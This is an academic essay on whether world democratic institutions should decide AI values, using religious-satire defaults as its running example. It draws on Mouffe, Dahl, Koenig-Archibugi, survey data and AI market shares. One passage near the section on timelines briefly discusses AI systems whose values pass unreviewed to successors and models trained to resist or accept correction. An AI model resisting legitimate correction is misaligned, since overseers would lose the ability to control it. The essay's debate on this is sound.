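In *Democracy in a Multipolar World*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2009) starts from the claim that people form a "we" only by distinguishing themselves from a "they". The two groups need not be hostile, but they can always become so. She also holds that every social order excludes alternatives and depends on power, so none is simply neutral or rational. In her view, democracy cannot abolish conflict, but it can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over ideas while accepting each other's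 right to defend them. Mouffe calls this kind of conflict agonism.

Mouffe thinks a world order with a single model of democracy and rights would have no room for adversaries. Its supporters would mistake their own values for humanity's and treat those who rejected them as enemies of civilisation. Dissent without a legitimate outlet would then be more likely to turn violent. In *The Illusion of Purity*, a critical study of Mouffe, Thaler (2010) explains the logic of her argument: humanity includes everyone, so a group that claims to be humanity has to find its "they" among human beings, and may come to regard them as less than human.

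Religious satire illustrates this worry. If a world majority declared an AI assistant's help with satire a human right, a believer who objected would count as an opponent of human rights rather than as someone who had lost a vote on a disputed question.

Mouffe (2010), in *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar*, concludes that a "World Republic" could only be the rule of one dominant power. She prefers a world of several large regional poles, each with its own institutions and values, that make practical agreements with one another. She names China as a likely pole. Some poles would not be democracies, but she thinks such a world would be less violent than one under a single power.

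A single world order could probably still give dissent a legitimate form, since an elected parliament gives dissenters seats, the right to speak and another election to fight. Archibugi, citing Mouffe, describes his aim as moving world politics from antagonism to agonism. Mouffe answers that adversaries within a state share some principles and disagree about what they mean, whereas the world has no political community to supply shared principles. The lack of a world people is therefore a problem here too, though a less serious one if a parliament decides only a few subjects.

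Thaler's own objection is that if the regional poles deal with one another purely from strength, nothing rules out war, and the weaker ones have reason to acquire nuclear weapons. To be adversaries instead of enemies, as Mouffe wants, they need common rules about who counts as a legitimate contender and what contenders may not do. Thaler argues that Mouffe therefore needs a minimal universal morality after all, and he suggests human rights as its content.

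Thaler is right that the regional poles in Mouffe's proposal need common rules, but those rules could be less demanding than he suggests. A ban on aggression and a habit of keeping treaties might be enough for peace between regions, but they would not protect a dissident from her own government, which is a serious gap in the proposal. By Mouffe's own account every order excludes alternatives, so a regional bloc that forbade religious satire would exclude the dissident just as a world order would.

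### Parliaments and rights as European exports

Mouffe also makes a version of the postcolonial charge. She describes liberal democracy as two traditions, individual rights and popular rule, that came together in a particular Western history. Other societies could combine popular rule with different values. One of her examples, taken from the legal scholar Noah Feldman, is a constitution under which an elected legislature enacts Islamic law and judges review the results. She adds that parliaments modelled on those of the colonial powers left many African countries bitterly divided, and that governments of national unity might suit them better.

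She follows the philosopher Raimundo Panikkar on rights. He asks what purpose human rights serve in Western culture and whether other cultures serve the same purpose by other means. If the purpose is to protect human dignity, some societies may do so more through duties and community membership than through claims against the state. Such a society might restrain satire that mocks believers in order to protect their dignity, without denying that the satirist has dignity too.

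Postcolonial critics therefore object that cosmopolitan democracy, like colonial rule, judges every government's legitimacy by institutions that express one culture's idea of a person. The weakest premise of this objection is that an institution still belongs to the culture in which it arose. *Global Democracy* traces early democracy to city-states in Mesopotamia as well as Greece, and people elsewhere have made even the institutions that did come from Europe their own. Indians, for example, have voted in national elections for over seventy years, and it would be strange to call this a foreign custom.

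It is also unclear who speaks for a culture. Mouffe admits that authoritarian rulers sometimes use "Asian values" as an excuse, and wants the people concerned to decide such questions for themselves. But they can decide only if they can criticise the official answer without going to prison. So no one can know whether a society rejects freedom of expression unless its members already have something close to it. This supports a right to argue that people should be free to mock a prophet, but it doesn't establish a right to mock one.

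### Anticolonial plans for world order

Adom Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) complicates the charge further by showing that anticolonial leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Eric Williams of Trinidad and Michael Manley of Jamaica wanted to change the world order as well as create independent states. They feared that new states in an unequal world would remain under foreign economic control. They used the UN to make self-determination a right, planned federations in Africa and the Caribbean, and in the 1970s demanded a New International Economic Order that would give poorer states more control over trade and resources.

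Nkrumah's *Africa Must Unite* (1963) proposed a continental parliament with two houses, one of which would represent all states equally. Nkrumah, one of the best-known opponents of empire, therefore wanted a parliament above the state. He and his allies objected to their unequal place in the world's institutions and sought to build better ones.

However, they mainly wanted equality between states and a redistribution of wealth. Several tolerated little opposition at home (Nkrumah made Ghana a one-party state in 1964). Their history therefore gives more support to common institutions in which poor countries have real power than to a direct vote for individuals. It also gives some support to Zolo. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted a charter of states' economic rights and duties by 120 votes to 6, but the six included the United States, Britain and West Germany, and rich countries largely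 ignored the charter.

*Political-legal cosmopolitanism* quotes the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who suspects that cosmopolitanism appeals to frequent travellers because it promises virtue "without a radical redistribution of wealth or power". A world parliament that debated how AI should behave but did not redistribute chips, data centres and profits would deserve that criticism. Boaventura de Sousa Santos, a Portuguese sociologist, responds by calling for a cosmopolitanism from below. His version includes victims of local intolerance among the people who need support from across borders, so it gives dissidents a claim on outsiders that Mouffe's regional poles do not.

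Scholte (2014), in *Reinventing global democracy*, finds both state-based and cosmopolitan models inadequate. According to *Global Democracy*, he wants to rethink popular rule around five principles:

- **Transscalarity:** people govern through connected local, national, regional and global arenas.
- **Plural solidarities:** people can act together as members of many kinds of group, including a faith or a class.
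- **Transculturality:** different ways of life negotiate with one another, including over what democracy means.
- **Egalitarian distribution:** people share resources fairly enough to take part.
- **Ecology:** popular rule takes account of the natural world on which people depend.

These principles would improve the discussion of satire, because believers could take part as a cross-border community and explain an injury that a secular assembly might overlook. But the principles leave open who decides if the negotiation fails. Scholte rejects parliaments as the standard answer, but an AI assistant still has to respond when someone asks for a joke about a prophet, and without an agreed procedure the company that runs it will go on deciding how.

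Dissatisfaction with the older models has since grown. In *Post Post-Cold War Democratic Theory*, Culp and Sawyer (2026) connect the effort to make democratic theory less parochial with the erosion of democracy in the liberal countries that used to serve as its model.

### Decolonial criticism of AI values

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), the AI researchers Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac apply these ideas to their own field. They argue that AI development can repeat colonial patterns, for example when companies test systems on people in poorer countries or pay them little to label data. They want developers to learn from the communities their systems affect, instead of assuming that knowledge flows only outwards from the centre.

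Kush Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) objects to companies training models on one moral outlook as if it were universal. Varshney proposes open models that communities could adapt, and he draws on a Hindu concept of duties that vary with a person's situation. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to empires that take other people's data and labour and justify this with a mission to benefit humanity. She contrasts them with Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition from recordings its community had agreed to provide.

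These writers object to who decides and to the idea that one answer should hold everywhere. A world assembly would meet much of the first objection. If seats followed population, Asia and Africa would hold more than three quarters of them, even if the assembly's form was European. The second objection would remain, because a vote would still set one answer for everyone, as a company's rulebook does.

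Varshney's remedy fits satire better than either. A religious community could have an assistant that refuses to write it, and a group of comedians could have one that helps. But whoever adapts a community's model also decides for its dissidents. Openness would help a dissident mainly by letting her run her own model. It would not help a believer who objects to what comedians write with theirs. A model that anyone can alter is also harder to keep from helping with weapons.

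### A world majority or a company

A world majority's decision may impose less on people than a company's in some ways and more in others. Suppose a world parliament votes by 55% to 45% that AI assistants should write religious satire by default. A believer on the losing side encounters the same texts as he would if a company had made that decision, but he had a vote, his representatives could make his case, and he can campaign to reverse the result. However, a company decides only for its own products, while the parliament's rule covers every assistant and has the authority of humanity behind it. He may find a company's default easier to dismiss as the opinion of one firm.

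If the vote goes the other way, the effect on the dissident depends on whether the parliament has set a default or a fixed limit. She can override a default with a one-sentence instruction to write the satire anyway. If the parliament has set a fixed limit, every compliant assistant will refuse her. She would then be worse off than under a restrictive company with permissive competitors, even though she had a vote and the company's customers do not.

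If users can change a default, a majority's choice of it imposes less on them than a company's, because they have a say in the choice and can still opt out. A fixed limit set by a majority can impose more than one set by a company, and needs a stronger justification than majority support. The comparison also depends on competition between companies, because if the leading ones all adopted the same restriction, a user who disagreed would have neither a vote nor an alternative.

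Zolo would add that the parliament might not bind everyone equally. If the United States and China exempted their own companies, a world ban on satire would restrict a small developer in Nairobi but not the most widely used assistants.

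## Could world democratic institutions be founded, and would they work?

A world parliament would change little about AI if it exempted American and Chinese companies, yet the governments of those two countries could obstruct most attempts to found one. Sceptics draw different conclusions from such obstacles. Some think world democracy is impossible, but to show this they would have to find a condition that democracy always needs and the world cannot meet. Others think it is only unlikely, a judgement that depends on who wants it and who can stop it. Still others think people could reach it only by giving up or living through more than they should accept.

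### Dahl on size and bargaining

Robert Dahl comes closest to claiming that world democratic institutions are impossible. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he argues that international organisations cannot be democratic, though he also says more cautiously that such an organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". One of his reasons is that a world government would be so large that an ordinary citizen's opportunities to take part effectively in its decisions would "diminish to the vanishing point" (quoted in Koenig-Archibugi, *Is global democracy possible?*, 2011).

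Dahl's *What Political Institutions Does Large-Scale Democracy Require?* (2015) gives the arithmetic behind this view. Ten committee members who speak for ten minutes each need an hour and forty minutes. Ten thousand citizens would need more than two hundred eight-hour days. Electing representatives does not solve the problem, because a member of the US House who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adults in a district would need over twenty years. In a world parliament of 800 seats, a member would have about seven million adult constituents and need about 400 years.

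These figures do not establish a maximum size for a democracy. A member of India's lower house has about 1.8 million registered voters, and meeting each of them for ten minutes would take about a century. A world constituency would be about four times as large. Anyone who accepts India as a democracy but considers a world constituency too large needs a reason to set the limit between 1.8 million and seven million.

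Dahl also recognised that citizens gain something in return for their lost influence, because a larger unit can deal with problems that a smaller one cannot. Koenig-Archibugi cites an earlier book in which Dahl and Edward Tufte wrote that a "reasonable democrat" might give up some personal influence for a government better able to act. For a Kenyan voter, this exchange looks good when the issue is AI help with making pathogens, which Kenya cannot prevent alone, but worse when it is religious satire, where her own parliament can do more.

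Dahl's other reason is that international organisations are "bureaucratic bargaining systems", in which leaders and officials settle matters among themselves. He finds such bargaining inside democracies too, where elections limit what elites may agree on. But those limits are often broad, and they loosen each time authority passes further from citizens, from representatives to administrators and then to international bodies. The closed session that settled the EU's AI Act is a fair example of such bargaining.

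A directly elected world parliament would remove some of those steps, so this argument applies more strongly to an advisory assembly of national parliamentarians. But an elected parliament would still have to bargain with governments over anything it wanted enforced. Dahl concludes that people should openly admit that international decisions will not be democratic. That is too strong as a prediction, but such openness would make it harder for a UN body or an AI company to present a consultation as the consent of the people.

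### A search for necessary conditions

Koenig-Archibugi tests the claim that world democratic institutions are impossible. He treats something nobody has yet observed as possible unless it would violate a necessary condition that research supports. He looks for such conditions in the history of countries that became democratic and in the history of changes in relations between states.

| Supposed condition for democracy | What Koenig-Archibugi finds |
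|---|---|
| A shared culture | Across 166 countries, ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions have no significant effect on democracy |
| Prosperity | Between 1950 and 1990, democracy emerged at almost every level of income, though it lasted longer in richer countries |
| Economic equality | Brazil and South Africa were democracies with inequality scores of about 59 out of 100; the whole world scored 64 in 1998 |
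| A small population | Across more than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000, larger countries did better on three measures of democracy and rights, with no significant difference on a fourth |
| A state with a monopoly of force | The early United States lacked one, and EU law achieves high compliance without a central police force |

Koenig-Archibugi uses India to answer the possible objection that a country can do without one of these conditions but not several at once. India became a democracy while it was poor, populous, divided by caste and extremely diverse in language.

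The only condition he finds that seems necessary is a central authority, though less than a full state, that can protect people's right to take part and get decisions carried out. The world now has too little of this. Realists argue that it could never get enough by democratic means. They say separate states come under one authority when one conquers the others, which produces an empire, or when several unite against a common threat. The whole world could not unite that way because nobody would be left outside to threaten it.

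Koenig-Archibugi replies that states have also changed their relations for other reasons. Of 121 cases of national independence between 1816 and 1980, only 23 involved fighting between local and imperial forces. He attributes much of the later decolonisation to the spread of ideas about self-determination and racial equality, which made empires harder to justify. European governments likewise gave power to a parliament they could not control, largely because they worried their union lacked democratic legitimacy.

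Koenig-Archibugi's argument is a good answer to anyone who claims to know that world democracy cannot happen. It does much less to show that it is likely, and he accepts that the transition may be very unlikely. India's founders inherited courts, an army and a civil service, so they had a government to democratise, whereas the founders of a world parliament would have to create the authority and make it democratic at the same time. Decolonisation is also an awkward precedent, because the imperial powers gave up colonies but kept their own sovereignty.

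In *The Universal Republic* (2024), Koenig-Archibugi turns to a more ambitious proposal, examining whether a democratic world state would be feasible and desirable. A Democracy Without Borders article about the book notes that even committed cosmopolitans, such as the philosophers Seyla Benhabib and Martha Nussbaum, reject a world state.

### Democracies that began small

In *Global Democracy: In the Beginning* (2010), Robert Goodin argues that national democracies began small and partial. A ruler first had to answer to a few powerful people about a few matters, and later to more people. Goodin therefore thinks sceptics should compare today's international bodies with the beginnings of national democracy, not with a modern state where every adult can vote.

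Dahl's own history of democracy supports him. Monarchs first summoned representatives largely to raise money, especially for wars, and reformers later used these assemblies for democratic purposes. Britain had elections to a legislature in the thirteenth century, but women in Belgium, France and Switzerland could not vote in national elections until after the Second World War. Judged against this history, an advisory UN parliamentary assembly would be a recognisable beginning for a world parliament, even with no power over companies.

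A weak world assembly might also stay weak. People remember the assemblies that gained power, but French kings did not summon the Estates General at all between 1614 and 1789. Goodin's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss an assembly for being weak, but it doesn't suggest that the assembly will become strong. The assemblies that did took centuries.

### Who would have to agree

The legal routes to a world assembly differ mainly in whose consent they require.

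| Route | Who must agree | Can one great power block it? | What it could create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary body of the General Assembly (Article 22 of the UN Charter) | Probably two thirds of the members voting | No | An advisory assembly |
| Charter amendment (Article 108) | Two thirds of all UN members, who must vote for it and then ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | Yes | A UN organ with new powers |
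| Charter review conference (Article 109) | Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Security Council members to call it; the same ratifications as an amendment to adopt its results | It can block the results but not the conference | A redesigned UN |
| Separate treaty | The founding states, perhaps 20 to 30 | No | An elected assembly for those states, open to others |
| Transformed Inter-Parliamentary Union | Its member parliaments, and the General Assembly for a formal role in the UN | No | An advisory assembly of national parliamentarians |

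A world parliament that included nearly every country and was founded without facing a veto would be an advisory body. The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a matter such as AI, so an assembly it created could not bind companies.

States that can veto a reform sometimes come to accept it. In 1963 France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 1965. However, enlargement let the permanent members keep their veto, and an amendment that allowed a parliament to make binding law would take far more power from them.

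Falk and Strauss favour the separate treaty. They suggest that 20 to 30 countries from different regions and at different levels of wealth could found an elected assembly and let others join later. The International Criminal Court began in a similar way, without the United States, China or India.

This route has an advantage for AI that it lacks for nuclear weapons, because if the founders included several large markets, they could require every assistant sold there to follow the assembly's rules, wherever the developer was based. The US and Chinese governments would not have to consent, though either could retaliate. But an assembly of 30 countries would not represent the world, and its rules could still affect people elsewhere if developers applied them worldwide, as happens with some EU rules through the "Brussels effect".

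Some steps need even less agreement. Archibugi and Held point out that any state can decide alone to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and that 66 had done so by 2011. Such steps strengthen the courts that a world parliament would need, and states can take them before a parliament exists.

### Who might push for it

Archibugi and Held admit that two decades of proposals had achieved "very modest results". They expect any world parliamentary assembly to lack effective powers in the short and medium term. To identify people who might change this, they distinguish an interest in reform from a willingness to mobilise for it, and consider each group's resources and access.

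The largest group that could benefit from a vote in world institutions is the dispossessed, the very poor people who are most exposed to economic, political and environmental crises. Poor people benefited in a similar way when they gained the vote within states. But the dispossessed have so little power that they rely on aid agencies, campaign groups and even Western celebrities to speak for them.

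Archibugi and Held note that migrants, who have fewer rights than the citizens they live among, have sometimes organised successfully. Their examples are the Great American Boycott in the United States and the Sans-Papiers movement in France, which had support from unions and other groups. These campaigns show that people without a vote can mobilise, but they are weaker evidence of demand for world institutions because they sought rights from national governments.

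A campaign for a public say in AI values would face the same mismatch between need and resources. A dissident who wants AI help with satire may have the most at stake, but she cannot campaign openly. AI companies have money and access, and those that face conflicting national laws may want a single world rule and a part in writing it.

The best-organised supporters of a world decision on this question might be religious. Churches and other religious bodies already have members, money and leaders in many countries. Governments have also acted on believers' behalf, as when Muslim-majority states won a series of UN resolutions against the "defamation of religions" between 1999 and 2010. If groups like these did most to found an assembly, they could influence its powers and early agenda before dissidents were as well organised.

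### What people say about a world government

Opponents and advocates of world government have tended to assume that the public is against it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested this assumption in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, which surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly divided respondents into groups and gave each group a different description of the proposal, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the description.

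One group heard only of a world government. Other groups heard either that it would be democratic, with people represented through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation", or that it would have the right and power to deal with global issues while national governments kept control of everything else. Another group heard both descriptions. In ten countries in 2021, Ghassim and Pauli added versions about the coronavirus pandemic. The table gives the share who supported each version.

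| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Dealing with global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and dealing with global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Dealing with issues like the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and dealing with issues like the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

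The United States was the only country without majority support for the democratic world government that would deal with global issues. Of the Americans who answered, 55% opposed it, and 70% opposed a world government when given no description of it. In the other 16 countries, support for the democratic version ranged from 56% in Russia to around 80% in countries such as India, and was 71% in China. The leading AI companies are in the United States, where most respondents opposed the idea, and in China, where the government does not need to follow public opinion.

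These results refute the assumption that people everywhere reject world government. Like Global Nation's survey, they provide little evidence about whether people would accept losing a world vote. Respondents also had no neutral option, and among those who supported the full description, the largest group chose only "somewhat support". Ghassim and Pauli recruited people online, which favours those with better internet access.

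Support for a world parliament is lower when surveys let people stay neutral. Democracy Without Borders' *Global public opinion on a world parliament* (2026) reports that a 2025 Nira Data survey, covering 101 countries with 90% of the world's population, found 40% in favour, 27% against and 33% neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries. Democracy Without Borders campaigns for such a parliament, and its description of the proposal, a "citizen-elected world parliament to handle global issues", mentions two attractions and no drawbacks. However, the organisation treats the large neutral share as a sign that many people don't know the idea and could change their minds.

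About 60% of people who took a side were in favour, which is not far below Ghassim and Pauli's results. The neutral option may therefore explain much of the apparent gap, though one survey concerned a government and the other a parliament.

Approving of a reform in a survey commits people to nothing, and they may do so without feeling much need for it. Ghassim has also found that most people see no severe global democratic deficit. If so, a campaign for a world assembly would have many sympathisers but few people angry enough to make it an election issue. Governments could then found an assembly with public approval, but they would be under little pressure to do so.

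### The price of getting there

In the 2025 survey, the 16 countries where opponents outnumbered supporters were all democracies, and most were rich. Democracy Without Borders suggests that people in free countries may fear harm to what they already have, while people elsewhere may hope that a world parliament would advance democracy at home. Both attitudes are reasonable. A Dane who shares power with the world gives up part of a vote that works, but someone who has never had a free vote gives up much less. The Dane would lose little if the parliament dealt only with matters that Denmark cannot control anyway, but would lose more if it could also decide what Danish comedians may ask an AI assistant to write.

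Ghassim and Pauli cite several writers who think a world government may also require a catastrophe. Governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars, and the International Criminal Court after mass killings in Rwanda and Yugoslavia. If a catastrophe were necessary, nobody should hope for the conditions that would produce a world government, and an AI catastrophe severe enough to unite governments might leave little of their societies intact.

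A disaster would not be enough either. The coronavirus pandemic killed millions of people, and governments responded in 2025 with a treaty that expressly denies the World Health Organization any power to direct national laws. Advocates therefore have good reason to prefer small, reversible steps, even though these take time.

### Whether a parliament would come too late

| Institution | Starting point | Later stage | Time between them |
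|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | First meeting, 1952 | Equal lawmaking power in most fields, 2009 | 57 years |
| International Criminal Court | Proposal in the General Assembly, 1989 | Treaty in force, 2002 | 13 years |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Main high-risk rules apply, December 2027 | More than 6 years |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments' agreement, 2024 | First meeting in Geneva, 2026 | Less than 2 years |

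Governments set up the Dialogue quickly because it cannot bind them. An existing legislature can also act quickly when its members agree, as the EU did when it banned nudification apps. Building a new institution and persuading states to obey it take much longer.

Forecast timelines for AI are far shorter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly in its next update and sharply in November 2026. The November update's forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially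 slow down.

These dates have moved by a year or more within months, so they could move back. But even if the forecasts are twenty years too early, such AI would still arrive almost four decades before 2084, when a UN assembly founded in 2027 would reach equality with governments if it gained power at the European Parliament's pace.

A world assembly's late arrival would do limited harm if developers could still change the values in question. A company can revise its default on religious satire and retrain its models, as companies already do with other defaults. If the assembly decided differently in 2060, it could order the change. Dissidents and believers would have lived for decades under a rule they had no part in making. That would be an injustice, but the assembly could end it.

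Other choices may be harder to undo. If AI systems do most of the work of training their successors, a developer's early choices about a system's values, and about whether it accepts correction and from whom, could pass into later systems with little human review. A developer that trained its systems to obey only the company, or a government that gained sole control of them, could leave a later parliament with formal authority but nobody able to carry out its decisions.

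The urgent task is therefore to keep AI values open to revision, which doesn't require a world parliament. Companies could publish the values they choose and train their models not to resist legitimate changes. They could also commit to handing over specified decisions once an authorised body exists. National laws or a treaty among willing states would make such promises more reliable, since a company can withdraw a voluntary one.

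Keeping an AI's values open to change is also dangerous, because a dictator could change them as well as a parliament. Someone would have to decide which bodies count as legitimate before any world institution could settle the question. Future voters would also have grown up with the AI assistants whose values they were voting on. If an assistant had refused for thirty years to joke about any prophet, many voters might regard the refusal as ordinary good manners and vote to keep it.

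## Does the worldwide reach of AI strengthen the case?

If people in Lima, Lagos and Oslo grow up with the same few AI assistants, the companies behind those assistants will have an influence across borders that few governments have ever had. Several writers treat this reach as a reason to put AI values under public control. Their points combine into an argument for world institutions, though none of them makes it in full:

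1. A few AI models serve people in most countries.
2. Each model has largely the same values for all its users.
3. Those values shape people's lives in ways they cannot easily escape.
4. No single state can give all those people a say.
5. Power of this kind needs democratic authorisation.
6. World democratic institutions are therefore needed to authorise it.

Much of the first, second and fifth premises comes from Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). He observes that Claude operates in dozens of countries with values that a team in San Francisco chose. No democratic body has authority over such choices, and he calls this lack a "political community deficit". The third premise comes mostly from *The Right to AI* by Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), which treats AI as infrastructure that people depend on, like utilities or schools, and should therefore manage together.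 Erman and Furendal add that AI's effects cross borders, so national rules alone cannot deal with them. In its proposal for an AI Assembly, Democracy Without Borders reaches a conclusion close to the sixth step, while Abiri leaves open what form the public institutions should take.

### A few developers in nearly every country

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by how much people use it. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis of 37 countries, finds that nearly everyone who visits a chatbot's website visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. On average, the share of the population visiting at least one of these three rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later.

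Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Here the total is nearly 4,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an even higher share for ChatGPT, based on an estimate that includes use through apps.

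However, most adults do not use AI yet. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used it in the first quarter of the year. The OECD's 37 countries also do not include China or any African country. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the Chinese assistant DeepSeek is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and is quickly becoming more popular across Africa. The first premise is therefore true of countries but not yet of most people, because the small number of American and Chinese companies that serve nearly every country usually reach only a minority of its population.

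### What companies let governments change

OpenAI's red lines, such as its refusal to let its models enable weapons of mass destruction, apply everywhere. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) also promises that localising ChatGPT may change its language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

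The promise about balance covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), adapted to the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. Someone who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. Other people in the country would keep the global version, without content that Emirati law prohibits.

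Anthropic also makes exceptions for some customers. Abiri points out that Claude's constitution covers the company's general-access models and that models for the US military need not follow it.

The second premise is therefore only roughly true, but the exceptions add little democratic control. A monarchy and a defence department negotiated different terms with a company, which could have refused. Ordinary Emiratis had no more say in the special version than in the standard one.

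Values also overlap between companies. Chalkidis found that, with very few exceptions, developers limit alignment to making models helpful, harmless and honest. Two developers who share these aims can still treat religious satire differently if they disagree about whether mocking a prophet is harmful.

### Whether people can escape

Users can switch assistants easily. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Fortune (2026). Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) describes a wave of departures called "QuitGPT" and a rise in Claude's share, both of which had subsided by April 2026. Users can therefore punish a company they dislike, though many of them end up with another of the same three companies.

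They can also leave all three by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. This market is concentrated too. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 942 million downloads of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by March 2026. By February, 69% of the altered models that people shared were versions of Qwen. *State of AI* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Qwen accounts for half of the open-weight models in 2026 papers that used a single model family.

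Dependence on Qwen is less worrying than dependence on ChatGPT, because a user who dislikes Qwen's values can retrain it. Most people won't do this, but they can download a version from someone who has. Albergotti notes that open models are becoming small enough to run on smartphones, and expects governments to find them harder to control than social media. So a dissident who wants help mocking the clergy may be able to avoid both a company's defaults and her government's restrictions, if she can safely obtain such a model.

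Exit helps only the person who chooses the model. A job applicant cannot switch the system an employer uses to rank her, and a patient cannot easily replace the one her hospital uses. A believer who changes his own assistant still cannot escape satire that other people request. The third premise is therefore weak for most private requests, but much stronger where an institution imposes a model on people or where one person's use of a model affects others.

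### Is a default a rule or a product feature?

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that online platforms and AI developers govern people when they decide what their systems will show, write or refuse. He compares their policies to laws because the policies limit speech and opportunity for very large numbers of people. A company could answer that a magazine's refusal to print religious satire is an editorial policy, and that its readers aren't entitled to vote on it.

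Whether the comparison with law or with a magazine is better depends on how much control people keep.

| Decision | Can the person concerned change it? | Can she avoid it? | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on religious satire, for a user | Yes, with an instruction | Yes | A product feature |
| The same default, for a believer who objects to it | No | Not if others share the texts | A business decision with effects on outsiders |
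| Refusal to help make a pathogen | No | Only by finding a model without the limit | A rule |
| How a model ranks job applicants | No | Only by applying elsewhere | A rule that employer and developer make together |
| An omission that national law requires | No | By using an uncensored model | A state's rule that a company enforces |

The satire default falls between a rule and a product feature. Users can override it, but many people don't change default settings, so it can affect how much satire a society produces without forbidding anyone to write it.

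Worldwide reach alone doesn't make the fifth premise true. Volunteers set Wikipedia's editorial policies for readers everywhere, and hardly anyone thinks this requires a world vote. Authorisation becomes necessary when a decision reaches many people and leaves them little room to change or avoid it. Abiri's evidence doesn't settle when authorisation is necessary, because he uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean people's belief that a company has the right to decide.

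### Climate change and social media

Climate change is a familiar example of a problem that needs a world decision, because everyone shares one atmosphere. AI values are like this in some cases but not in others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished shared goods by how separate contributions combine. Let *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on stand for each country's efforts. Protection from climate change depends roughly on their sum,

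*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ

so a large effort in one country can partly make up for a small one in another. Protection from a pathogen that someone makes with an AI model's help is closer to the smallest effort,

min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

because an attacker will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. A limit on such help therefore needs wider participation than climate policy does, though it asks much less of ordinary people.

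Satire fits neither formula. If an AI's default for satire is permissive in Denmark and restrictive in Pakistan, each country can have most of what it wants, although texts will cross borders.

Social media is a closer precedent, because a few companies decided what billions of people could say and see. Abiri argues that these services faced a crisis of legitimacy even though they were useful, because people questioned why a handful of companies should make the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such a body can help justify how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so.

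A common decision is less necessary for AI assistants than for social media. A social network needs common rules because its users share a space, whereas two people can use assistants with opposite settings and never notice. A person can also take a copy of an open model and use it alone just as well, but cannot do the same with Facebook, because its value lies in the other people who use it.

Other differences make AI values a more serious public concern. When a network deletes a post, the author usually knows what was removed and can complain. When an assistant writes a timid satire, the user has no bolder original to compare it with and may not realise that the company's values affected it. AI systems also carry out tasks, so their values can influence hiring, medical care and military operations. Social media companies have had worldwide reach for well over a decade, but no world democratic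 institution has emerged to govern them.

### Doing without a common world decision

Developers could let each user have an assistant with her own values, within a few fixed limits. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give a reason to doubt that this would remove the need for shared choices. An assistant that does whatever its user asks may reinforce impulses she later regrets. If it tries to infer her deeper values, it may impose its own interpretation on her. The paper also warns of "value collapse", in which people drift from what they originally cared about towards simpler goals that a machine can easily optimise. Somebody has to decide how an assistant should tell a lasting value from a passing wish, but developers could each decide this differently and let users choose. Personal values therefore remain a workable answer for requests that mainly affect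 the user.

AI could also be governed nationally, and one of Abiri's own principles favours this. He would have the rules for AI set by institutions that a political community already accepts as authoritative. Many countries have a parliament that is accepted in this way, but there is no such parliament for the whole world. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) compares six jurisdictions and finds that their AI policies express different values, such as individual rights in the European Union, social stability in China and sovereignty in South Africa. Separate national rules would respect these differences better than a single set of rules for the world.

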